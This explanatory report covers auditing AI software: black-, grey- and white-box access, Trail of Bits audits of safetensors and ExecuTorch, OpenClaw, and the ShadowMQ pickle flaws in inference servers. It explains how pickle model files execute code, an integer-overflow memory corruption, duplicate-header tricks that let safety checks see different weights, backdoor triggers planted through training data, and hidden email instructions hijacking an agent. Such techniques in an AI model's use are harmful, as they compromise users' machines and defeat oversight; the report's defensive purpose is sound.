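# Auditing the code behind AI models: open-source reviews and the limits developers place on outside access

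## What there is to audit in an AI system

A code audit is a planned examination of a program's source code, by people who did not write it, that produces a list of findings. Companies, governments and non-profits have long paid for such audits to find security holes in ordinary software. Auditing is harder at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They publish some of their software but keep most of it private, and much of what people want to know about a model is not in the software.

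The core of an AI system is the model, which has an architecture, a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, the numbers learned in training. Together, the architecture and weights determine the model's outputs. The system also includes the programs and data used to produce the weights, test them or put them to use.

| Part | What it does | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, such as PyTorch | Supply the mathematical operations for training and running models | Anyone, where the framework is open source |
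| Inference servers, such as vLLM | Load a trained model and answer requests with it | Anyone, for the open-source ones; only staff, for those a developer writes for its own use |
| Developer tools, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI | Run on the customer's machine and send requests to the model | Anyone, where the developer has published the source |
| Training code | Feeds data to the model and adjusts the weights | The developer's staff |
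| Training data | Gives the model its examples | The developer's staff; outsiders get a summary at most |
| Weights | Determine the outputs, with the architecture | The developer's staff; anyone, for an open-weight model |
| Evaluation code | Sets the model test tasks and scores the answers | The developer's staff; anyone, for public tests |
| Deployed service | Receives requests, adds instructions, runs the model and returns the result | Customers see what goes in and what comes out |

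The word "open" can mislead because it may describe only part of a system. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training code and data private. Likewise, readers can learn little about the code on a company's servers from the public source code of its developer tool.

### Following one request

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command-line tool that writes and edits code, is open source, so readers can see where the public part of the system ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) sets out the steps the tool follows when, for example, a programmer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

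Codex adds to that sentence before sending it. On the programmer's machine, it assembles a package with three main fields: standing instructions for the model, a list of tools the model may call (running a shell command, for instance), and a series of messages. The programmer's sentence comes after a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions the user has saved, and a note of the current folder. Anyone can read the code that does this. A reviewer could learn, for example, that the sandbox, which limits what a command may touch, covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

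Codex then sends the package over the internet to OpenAI's Responses API, the interface outside programs use to reach the company's models. The public code ends here. OpenAI's server arranges the package into a prompt and adds a system message, which OpenAI controls and which carries more weight than any other instruction. Software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens, which software converts back into text. In Bolin's example, the first result is a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command on the programmer's machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user.

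The model's reasoning reaches the customer as a short summary plus an encrypted block that the customer cannot read. Codex stores the block and returns it to OpenAI, which decrypts it only on its server. A reviewer with all the Codex source code and a recording of all the traffic would therefore still lack part of the material the model worked from.

The private systems between the API and the weights can also cause problems when the model itself has no fault. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced user complaints about the quality of its Claude models to its infrastructure, which runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. The technology news site InfoQ (2025) summarised the three faults. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's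 chips corrupted some outputs for several days. A latent bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, affected another model for almost two weeks. An auditor who had examined only the weights would presumably have found none of these faults.

### What a code audit involves

An audit starts by setting its scope, because hardly anyone can afford a review of all the code. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source projects, says some projects have millions of lines of code and dozens of outside dependencies (other people's software that a program needs to run). Its managing director, Amir Montazery, told the FOSDEM conference in 2026 that scarce funding usually confines an audit to the riskiest areas and the most critical functions. To find those, auditors draw up a threat model, which is a simplified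 picture of the system, who might attack it, and how. Red Hat, a software company, advises in its guidance on audits that code that accepts input from the web or accesses a database deserves more attention than code that only draws a screen.

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests that a threat model may identify small pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, for someone to read with a specific question in mind. For example, the reader might check whether the software requires authorization when it should, or whether it checks its input.

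Static analysis tools examine code without executing it, looking for patterns that tend to be dangerous. They scale to very large programs, but Black and colleagues warn that they have trouble with authentication, access control and misused cryptography, and that almost every tool raises some false alarms. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. When a fuzzer finds a failure, it also supplies the input that caused it, which makes the fault hard to dispute and easier to repair. But fuzzers typically detect only gross failures such as crashes, so they usually miss cases where a program returns a wrong answer and keeps running.

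The auditors report their findings and grade each by severity, from informational (such as a misleading comment) to critical (such as a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on the server). The maintainers make repairs, and in a thorough audit the auditors return to check them. Trail of Bits, the security firm that published *Securing open-source infrastructure with OSTIF* (2024), lists such fix reviews among its regular services. When another firm, SRLabs, audited version 2.7 of the privacy software OpenVPN before its release, it also gave the maintainers its fuzzing programs and threat model to keep using. SRLabs reports that the release included all the important fixes. Montazery puts the share of findings fixed in OSTIF's audits at well over 90%, though that is the fund's own count.

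Even a good audit of this kind has a limited scope. Black and colleagues exclude configuration files, hardware and the specialised testing that machine-learning code needs from their guidelines, and they assume that the compiler works correctly. Anthropic's misconfigured servers and its compiler bug would both have fallen outside that scope.

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

An evaluation tests what a model does or can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks or questions, perhaps several hundred requests for help with a cyberattack, and counts how often it complies or succeeds. The resulting rate describes the model's behaviour under the conditions of the test. A code audit finds specific flaws, such as a function that uses a file name without checking it, even though an attacker can choose that name. An engineer can usually fix such a flaw by changing a few lines, but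 there may be no line to change when a model gives bad medical advice one time in fifty.

People use the word "audit" inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a much wider exercise than reading code, in which outside experts with access to confidential information verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against standards. This can include evaluating models and interviewing staff. A company may therefore announce an "audit" in which nobody read any source code.

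Testing has one clear advantage over reading. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least the ability to query the model, because the answers are concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. That seems right, though the evidence covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

### Why the source code does not settle the behaviour

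Take a small made-up case. A programmer writes 300 lines of code that train a model to predict the next word in a conversation. The code repeats one step many times. It takes a batch of text, measures how far the model's predictions missed, and adjusts the weights so as to miss by less:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on this batch

For each weight, the gradient gives the direction in which the error rises and how steeply it rises. The code contains the architecture, the step size and the update rule, and the batch comes from the data.

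Suppose a programmer uses the same 300 lines of training code to train two models on different customer-service transcripts. In one set, the agents refuse refunds to anybody without a receipt, and in the other they grant them. The first model will tend to refuse a refund without a receipt, and the second will tend to agree to one. An auditor who had read all 300 lines could not tell which model was which, because the code is identical for both.

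More seriously, someone could slip a few hundred extra transcripts into the stricter set in which a customer uses an odd phrase and gets the money at once. The model may well learn that pattern too. The code audit would still find nothing wrong, and an evaluation would miss the trick unless a tester happened to try the phrase.

Real training is more complicated than this, with several stages, random starting values, and often human ratings of the model's answers. A code review might still uncover serious problems. For example, a reviewer might discover that a filter meant to remove dangerous material from the data never ran, or that the code rewards the model for something its designers did not intend. But these findings concern how the weights were produced, and someone has to run the model to learn what it does now. Reading the weights is no substitute, because they are an enormous list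 of numbers with no explanatory comments.

### Practical difficulties

An auditor of a frontier system faces several obstacles even on questions that the code could answer. The code is large and changes constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It also has many dependencies, and Black and colleagues point out that someone may report a new vulnerability in old code at any time. Some of the most performance-critical code is specific to graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and fewer reviewers know that kind of programming well. The largest training runs cost far too much to repeat, so an auditor cannot rerun the code on the data to check that it produces the same weights. The code a company publishes or shows to an auditor may also differ from the code it runs, and checking this takes separate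 techniques.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

To describe how much of a model an outsider can reach, researchers borrow three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) supplies widely used definitions:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. Any paying customer has a version of it.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the intermediate values inside the network or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
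- **White-box access** covers the whole model, including the weights, and allows auditors to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further.

The same paper adds a category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Training code and data would fall into this category, so an auditor could have full white-box access to a model without seeing the code that trained it.

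Other authors define these levels of access differently, so a label means little without a list of what the auditor received. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as part of white-box access but says that training data typically is not. Brundage and colleagues include the data. They also treat access to the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before answering, as grey-box, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it under black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses grey-box for the logs, system prompts and records of tool calls that a business holds when it deploys another company's model. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's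 model would have grey-box access in that sense but might have only black-box access in the older sense.

Charnock and colleagues also treat access to the model as separate from information about it and time to work, both of which an evaluator needs. One tester might have the weights but only two days and no documentation, while another has a month and the company's internal test results but can only query the model. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material and contact that a company might open to auditors, from routing algorithms and records of computing use to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The list, which they call non-exhaustive, includes detailed documentation of how the developer trained the model but has no entry for the training source code itself.

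## Paid audits of open-source AI software: safetensors, ExecuTorch and OpenClaw

Anyone can read open-source software without permission, which removes most of the access problems of private AI code, but someone still has to pay skilled people to review it. Trail of Bits has done paid audits of several open-source AI projects. Its reports on two of them, the safetensors file format and PyTorch ExecuTorch, are detailed enough to follow a single flaw from discovery to repair. Both audits dealt mainly with what can go wrong when a program opens a model file.

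### How a model file can run code

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects from memory in a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python follows when it loads the file. Many of these instructions are simple, such as putting a number into a list. Others make Python import a function by name and call it with certain arguments, because some objects need a function call to set them up again.

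Whoever writes the file chooses the function, so an attacker can choose one that runs shell commands and use it to download and start a program. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the user has asked the model anything. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

*Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, warns that a PyTorch model file can give an attacker full control of the user's computer. Security specialists knew this and PyTorch's documentation acknowledged it, but according to EleutherAI it was not widely known among people who work in machine learning. The danger is clear on a site like the Hugging Face Hub, where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Hugging Face, the company behind the Hub, could do no more with existing PyTorch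 files than flag those that looked suspicious.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as an alternative, is a file format with no instructions in it, plus a library for reading and writing it. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header and then the data. The header is a piece of JSON, a common text format for labelled information. It describes each tensor in the file (a tensor is a block of numbers arranged in rows, columns and sometimes further dimensions) by its name, the type of number, its shape, and the positions in the data where it starts and ends. EleutherAI's post gives the example of a tensor called "embeddings", with 10 rows and 100 columns. PyTorch normally uses four bytes for each number, so the loader can check the header's figures against one another:

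10 × 100 elements × 4 bytes = 4,000 bytes = end position − start position

If the figures agree, the loader treats those 4,000 bytes only as numbers. The format has no way to name a function and call it, so an attacker would need to find a mistake in the loader.

### The safetensors review of March 2023

Safety was the main selling point of the safetensors format, so its backers wanted outside confirmation. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), the firm's catalogue entry for the audit, lists EleutherAI as the client. EleutherAI says it commissioned the audit jointly with Stability AI and Hugging Face, which developed the library.

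*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that took two consultants two person-weeks, between 20 and 24 March 2023. The consultants examined whether an attacker could use the library to run code or crash a program, whether it checked its input properly, and whether the specification was ambiguous. They ran static analysis tools, read the code, and wrote tests that saved and reloaded randomly generated tensors and compared the results. To get these tests to pass, they had to assume rules that were not in the specification, for example that a tensor's shape never includes a zero.

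The review produced ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. None was high.

One of the medium-severity findings was that the library did not check that the data stopped after the last tensor, so anyone could append a second file to a valid safetensors file. Because some formats, such as ZIP, allow extra data at the front, the combined file can be a "polyglot", valid in two formats at once. One program might load a harmless model from it while another loads a model with a backdoor. To demonstrate polyglots, the auditors published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four polyglot files.

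A related finding, which the auditors graded low, concerns duplicate labels in a file's JSON header. The JSON standard doesn't specify how programs should handle them. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader keeps the first. An attacker could list "embeddings" twice, with two different positions in the data, and third-party safetensors loaders would then read different weights from the same file. A company could therefore run its safety checks on one set of weights and use another.

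The finding of undetermined severity concerned a script in the project's repository that converted old, pickle-based PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded these files with PyTorch's `torch.load` function without any restriction, so a hostile file could run code on the machine during the conversion meant to make it safe. The auditors could not grade the flaw because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its Hub or what protections surrounded it. They advised turning on PyTorch's `weights_only` option or removing the script.

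On 26 April 2023, Trail of Bits checked the repairs and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The tenth was an informational finding about tensors with no elements. Hugging Face had banned them, but reversed the change after discovering that PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. Some of the repairs counted as resolved were much stronger than others. The library now refuses files with extra data at the end, which fixes that problem for everyone who uses it. For the conversion script, the developers added a warning and a request for confirmation. For the duplicate labels, they improved the documentation, which helps only if developers of other loaders read it.

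The headline of EleutherAI's announcement called the safetensors library "safe", while the auditors' summary said they had uncovered "significant flaws". The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because EleutherAI published the announcement after the repairs and acknowledged in it that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The announcement also said that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That statement is fair to the format and its loader, but it leaves out that the conversion script could run an attacker's code.

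The review led Hugging Face to make safetensors a standard part of Transformers, its widely used model library, and to plan to make it the default format for saving models. The project has since moved to the PyTorch Foundation, and a supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

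### The flaw in `weights_only`

Many people still had pickle files to load, and PyTorch's documentation described loading them with `weights_only` as safe. With the option on, PyTorch was supposed to accept tensors and a few other simple types of data and refuse instructions to call arbitrary functions.

Ji'an Zhou, a security researcher, showed that a model file could still make the computer run an attacker's commands when PyTorch loaded it with `weights_only` set to true. PyTorch's advisory of 18 April 2025, listed in the GitHub Advisory Database as *PyTorch* (2025), describes this flaw, CVE-2025-32434, and rates it critical. The entry *CVE-2025-32434* in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixes the flaw.

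Dahlgren and colleagues had recommended this option two years earlier. Their advice was sensible, since it followed PyTorch's documentation and unrestricted loading was worse. But the option belonged to PyTorch, a dependency outside the scope of their safetensors audit, so they had no realistic chance of finding the vulnerability in it. Anyone who took the advice in 2023 remained open to attack. Files in the safetensors format were not affected because loading them does not involve pickle.

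### ExecuTorch: nine weeks on a much larger target

ExecuTorch is the part of the PyTorch project that runs models directly on phones, embedded chips and other small devices. It loads a model from a file in its own format, PTE (Portable Tensor Executable), and executes it with a compact program called a runtime. The runtime is written in C++, which lets a faulty program write to memory it should not.

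*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) names OSTIF as the client, rather than ExecuTorch's developers. OSTIF's announcement credits Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security work, with helping to make the audit possible, but gives no sum. Under this arrangement, the maintainers get an audit without hiring the auditor, and the auditor answers to a client that did not write the code. The separation is incomplete because the PyTorch Foundation also belongs to the Linux Foundation.

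Three consultants reviewed ExecuTorch from 12 January to 11 February 2026, spending nine engineer-weeks in total, with full access to the source code and documentation. They concentrated on how the runtime reads PTE files and whether a malformed one could corrupt memory. The Python code that produces those files was not a main focus. The team also covered four of ExecuTorch's "backends", the components that pass work to particular kinds of chip, but did not examine the backends for Apple's CoreML, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and some others in depth. It also did not review the layers that connect ExecuTorch to Android and iOS, which is a considerable gap for software that people install on phones.

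Ready-made analysis tools found little. Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns, found nothing with either its public rules or the firm's private ones. CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis engine, found one issue. The Clang compiler, with extra warnings enabled, produced hundreds of warnings about careless conversions between number types, which the auditors combined into a single finding.

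The tools became more useful once the auditors knew which mistakes the programmers tended to make. They wrote five Semgrep rules for those mistakes, which found 26 more instances. They also built a fuzzer that fed malformed PTE files to the runtime, using a list of likely file fragments generated by a language model. According to the report, the fuzzer produced 23 of the 42 findings. ExecuTorch already had fuzz tests, and the auditors describe their fuzzer as relatively simple, so the developers could presumably have found many of these flaws themselves.

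Thirty-two of the findings concerned data validation: the runtime used values from the file without checking them. In one case, a check had its inequality reversed, so it accepted buffers that were too small. In another, the component for the XNNPACK backend did not verify its part of the file at all. A Python tool for developers also used pickle to load records from ExecuTorch, with no restriction on what they could run. Programmers have copied the same mistake from one inference server to another. The ExecuTorch team fixed the tool by setting `weights_only` to true, which is adequate only with a version of PyTorch that includes the 2025 fix.

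### A tensor with a size of zero

Unchecked arithmetic was the most common mistake in the code, and one of the eight high-severity findings was a security hole caused by an unchecked multiplication.

Computers usually store a size as a whole number with 64 binary digits. If the number cannot be negative, the largest value that fits is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding one resets it to 0, as a car's odometer rolls over after all nines. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns of one-byte elements would need 2⁶⁴ bytes, but a program that multiplied these numbers without checking for overflow would record the size as 0 bytes.

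ExecuTorch worked out a tensor's size by multiplying the number of elements by the bytes in each. It kept the number of elements as a signed 64-bit integer, a type that allows negative values and stops at 2⁶³ − 1. An attacker therefore wanted an element count small enough to fit in that type and a byte count just too large for the other. Cygan and colleagues built a test file with a three-dimensional tensor of four-byte numbers that does both:

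2²¹ × 2²¹ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶² elements (fits, and ExecuTorch stores it correctly)

2⁶² elements × 4 bytes = 2⁶⁴ bytes (does not fit, and ExecuTorch stores 0)

The file set aside a buffer of only 64 bytes for this tensor and placed the tensor's start 16 bytes into it. Before using the memory, the runtime checked that the tensor would fit:

start position + size ≤ buffer size, or 16 + 0 ≤ 64

The check passed. The model then called an operation that writes the same value into every element of a tensor. The operation used the element count, which was still correct, so it began to write 2⁶² numbers. The 48 bytes left in the buffer had room for 12. The operation wrote the thirteenth into whatever memory came next and kept going until the program reached memory it was not allowed to access and crashed.

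The demonstration ended with that crash, but the auditors argue that an attacker could choose the operation and the written values to overwrite data that determines which code runs next, potentially taking control of the program. In response, the ExecuTorch team added a check that runs when the model loads and rejects any tensor whose size would overflow.

Trail of Bits had found nearly the same error in safetensors three years earlier. That code also multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow, so a malicious file could pass the size check. But safetensors is written in Rust, a language that stops a program before it can access memory outside its own data. The file would have caused a crash, and the auditors rated the flaw as medium severity. Cygan and colleagues suggest that the ExecuTorch team consider a language with this protection for the next generation of the library.

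### Repairs, and a warning that remained

Trail of Bits delivered its draft report in February 2026 and checked the fixes from 27 to 29 April. The final report of 25 June includes the results of that check.

| Severity | Findings | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 19 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
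| Total | 42 | 37 | 3 | 2 |

Full fixes covered 88% of the findings, and full and partial fixes together covered 95%. Montazery's figure of well over 90% for OSTIF's audits in general therefore fits this case only if partial fixes count.

The two unresolved findings are minor. One is an infinite loop caused by XNNPACK, a third-party library, and the ExecuTorch team chose to leave it. Fixing the other requires an upper limit on the number of dimensions in a tensor, and the team had not agreed on one.

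One high-severity finding in ExecuTorch was only partly fixed. An old method of storing constants in PTE files allowed a model to change data that should have stayed fixed, corrupting memory. The developers added a switch to disable the old method and disabled it by default in the open-source version. The method still worked in their internal builds, although they said they planned to move away from it. Someone who read only the public code and its default settings would conclude that the problem was gone.

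Despite the repairs, the auditors advise developers in the final report not to load models from untrusted sources with ExecuTorch until its checks have improved significantly. They are also "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered", given the number of flaws they found in the limited part of the code they had time to cover.

OSTIF's announcement is milder than the audit report. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*, Woeste lists the findings by severity, says that the work was limited in scope and that the project would benefit from a complete review, and encourages users to install the latest release. The announcement omits the advice about untrusted models, which a developer choosing a library would probably most need to know.

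### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that lets a language model act on a person's behalf. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), a post by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the agent can browse the web, read and write files, manage a calendar and send emails, and that it works with messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The model can come from another company, and OpenClaw supplies the code that gives it access to the user's accounts and machine.

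OpenClaw became popular before many people had checked it. On 31 January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 21,639 copies exposed on the public internet, according to SecurityWeek. In February the program's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI. OpenClaw was to become a foundation with OpenAI's support, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. By then researchers had disclosed 73 vulnerabilities in the program. Fort's company, AISLE, which sells automated code analysis, says its AI system found 15 of them, including one critical flaw. Olson (2026) argued in a Bloomberg opinion column, *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, that making such an agent secure enough for businesses could take longer than the market realised.

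Trail of Bits lists an "OpenAI OpenClaw Audit" dated September 2026, beside an audit of part of Google's Private AI Compute service. The title suggests that OpenAI commissioned the work, which would make sense given its support for the project. The listing gives only a title and a month, with no scope, staff time or findings, so it is evidence that an audit took place but not that OpenClaw is now secure.

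The scope of an OpenClaw audit would matter a great deal. An auditor could look for familiar flaws, such as a missing check on who may send the agent commands. A harder problem arises when the agent reads an email containing hidden instructions and the model follows them. An auditor can review the code that limits the damage by restricting what the agent may do without approval, but measuring how often the model follows such instructions requires an evaluation of the model.

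OpenClaw's maintainers, most of whom have day jobs, also review reports and repairs on a continuing basis, according to a post on the OpenClaw website. They use automated tools including CodeQL and Semgrep, which found almost nothing in ExecuTorch until the auditors wrote their own rules. The tools may do better on OpenClaw, which is a very different program, but the ExecuTorch audit is a reason not to rely much on a clean scan.

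### What a paid audit establishes

The audits give strong evidence for the flaws they report. Cygan and colleagues supply files that crash ExecuTorch, and anyone can download the old version and test them. The reports also link most of the repairs to specific changes in the public code, so readers can check those repairs themselves.

A lack of findings is much weaker evidence, as the auditors point out. Both reports say in a notice that the work is "time-boxed" and often relies on information from the client, and that the findings "should not be considered a comprehensive list of security issues, flaws, or defects". The notice adds that automated tests may miss an unusual case or run out of time. The audits' results support this caution, even if the notice is standard legal wording. The safetensors audit produced ten findings in two person-weeks and the ExecuTorch audit 42 in nine, roughly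 five per person-week in each case. The similar rates may be a coincidence, since the two projects differ so much, but the number of findings evidently depends on the hours the client buys as well as on the quality of the code.

The absence of high-severity findings in safetensors is some evidence that the library has no such flaws, because it is small and does a simple job, and two people can read a good part of it in a week. The same result would be much weaker evidence for a codebase as large as ExecuTorch's. In both cases, the result applies only to the exact version of the code that the report identifies, not to anything added since.

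Even with full access to open-source code, auditors could not always tell how it was used. Dahlgren and colleagues could not say how serious the flaw in the conversion script was without knowing what ran on Hugging Face's servers. For ExecuTorch, the auditors had to rely on what the team told them about its plans for its internal builds.

A client can legitimately influence an audit in several ways, including by choosing what to examine. The safetensors report also defines a low-severity finding as one where the risk is small or "is not one the client has indicated is important", so the client's priorities can affect severity ratings. The commercial relationship is closer when a developer hires the auditor directly, as Hugging Face did for Gradio, its tool for building machine-learning web apps. Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2024), a sales brochure, quotes Hugging Face's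 praise for the auditors' work.

None of this seems to have softened the two reports, since an auditor anxious to please would be unlikely to tell the public to keep untrusted models away from the software under review. The organisations that commissioned the audits used gentler wording in their announcements. But the clients also chose to release these reports. Trail of Bits published the safetensors report at EleutherAI's request, and the ExecuTorch report is marked confidential and for OSTIF's internal use, so the decision to publish it was OSTIF's. A client could keep an embarrassing report private, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture of how paid reviews turn out.

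## The same flaws in many inference servers

A paid audit covers one version of one project. But AI projects borrow a lot of code and design from each other, so a flaw in one may also be in several others that nobody has audited. In November 2025, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* reported that Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, had found almost the same mistake in inference servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

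### One mistake in six projects

A large model may run on many graphics processors in several machines, so the parts of an inference server have to send each other messages. The affected servers did this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the object inside it with pickle, which can run code chosen by the sender. That is acceptable if only trusted programs can send messages. But these servers accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them, so anyone who could reach the right port might take control of the machine.

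In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security reports that its researchers noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for its Llama models, and then looked for it elsewhere. The table lists the findings Oligo reported. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

| Software | CVE number | Date | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON replaced pickle |
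| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A new engine became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | The server now authenticates messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | MessagePack, another data format, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | None | – | Incomplete when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | – | None when Oligo published |

The repairs are not equally strong. Meta and Modular switched to formats that hold only data, so a hostile message can no longer call a function. NVIDIA's server checks a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. This blocks senders who lack the key, but if the server still uses pickle after the check, anyone who obtains the key could presumably still attack. vLLM's change protects users who keep the default engine, but switching back to the old one would presumably restore the flaw.

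Oligo attributes the spread to copying. The evidence is clear for SGLang, whose vulnerable file starts with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also says that Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. For the other projects, it points to nearly identical code without tracing where the code came from. Oligo's account shows only that its researchers found Meta's vulnerability first, not that it was the root cause of the others, as The Hacker News calls it. Some of the programmers may have chosen the same convenience function independently. Oligo itself notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions and that code generators like ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe.

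The practical danger is also hard to measure. Oligo recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, so at least those two were exploitable. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in commercial use, but it doesn't say how many were vulnerable. The Hacker News lists two severity scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical) out of 10. Oligo's post ends by promoting its own product, which detects this kind of attack.

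### Why a repair does not reach the copies

If auditors had found every flaw in vLLM's message-handling code before anybody copied it, every project that copied the code would have benefited. If they audited it after the copying, they would report the flaw to vLLM and its maintainers would fix it there, but SGLang would still have the old file.

The problem is smaller when a project uses another project's code as a dependency. The project then lists the package and version it needs, and a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot can check that list against a database of known vulnerabilities and propose an update. A copied file does not appear on the list. The comment at the top of SGLang's file gives the code's source, but somebody has to read it, remember it on learning of the vLLM flaw, check what has changed since the code was copied, and write a separate fix. vLLM's own fix, a new engine, would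 have been little help to a project that had copied only part of the old one.

Many security scanners match software versions against the public CVE catalogue, so a company running SGLang, one of the two projects without CVE numbers, could have scanned its systems and seen no warning. Oligo Security calls such cases "shadow vulnerabilities". It lists xAI, Google Cloud, LinkedIn and many others as SGLang users, based on the project's GitHub page, but being named there doesn't show that a company ran the vulnerable part where an outsider could reach it.

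Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the risk to other projects that copied the flawed code. An attacker can read the change, work out what was wrong, and search those projects for the same flaw, so their maintainers need to search for it first.

### Known flaws in dependencies and running services

Even listed dependencies often stay out of date. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. It identified 482 Python packages that the code used and found 890 vulnerabilities listed for them in Snyk, a vulnerability database. Of the 33 repositories with a file specifying package versions, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

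That percentage probably overstates the danger. The researchers counted a repository if the package versions it allowed included any vulnerable one, even though a new user would often get a recent, fixed version. They also acknowledge that a model's code may list a package without ever calling the flawed function.

Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted a code change that the researchers could link to a vulnerability. When maintainers responded by updating a package, half the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release.

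Liu and colleagues also found that a median of 56.2 months passed between the release of a package's first vulnerable version and public disclosure of the flaw, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. They suggest that packages used for language models get less scrutiny. That may be right, but three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the vulnerabilities. Django is a general web framework and Ansible is a tool for managing servers, so the median may reflect the history of those three packages more than anything about language models.

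*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source AI projects. The researchers selected them from more than 4,000 records in vulnerability databases, security companies' reports and huntr, a platform that rewards people for reporting bugs. Two researchers classified each vulnerability by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Applications and user interfaces had the most, with 210 vulnerabilities in 21 projects, while model-serving software had only 21 in nine projects.

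About two-thirds of the 529 came from huntr, so the counts partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to look and don't establish that model-serving software is safer. ShadowMQ suggests that inference servers still had plenty of undiscovered flaws.

Wang and colleagues then used a search engine for internet-connected systems to locate copies of 21 of the projects, and found 63,243 that responded. They compared version numbers with the published advisories and estimated that 28,870 of these services (45.6%) had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, made up over 90% of the vulnerable services. The researchers did not test the flaws by attacking any of the services, so some may have had other protection.

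### Do language models bring new kinds of flaw?

If AI software contains new kinds of mistake, auditors will need new methods to find them. Two studies appear to disagree about whether it does. Wang and colleagues classify 98 of their 529 vulnerabilities (18.5%) as specific to language models, with distinct root causes. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) found no code weaknesses specific to language models.

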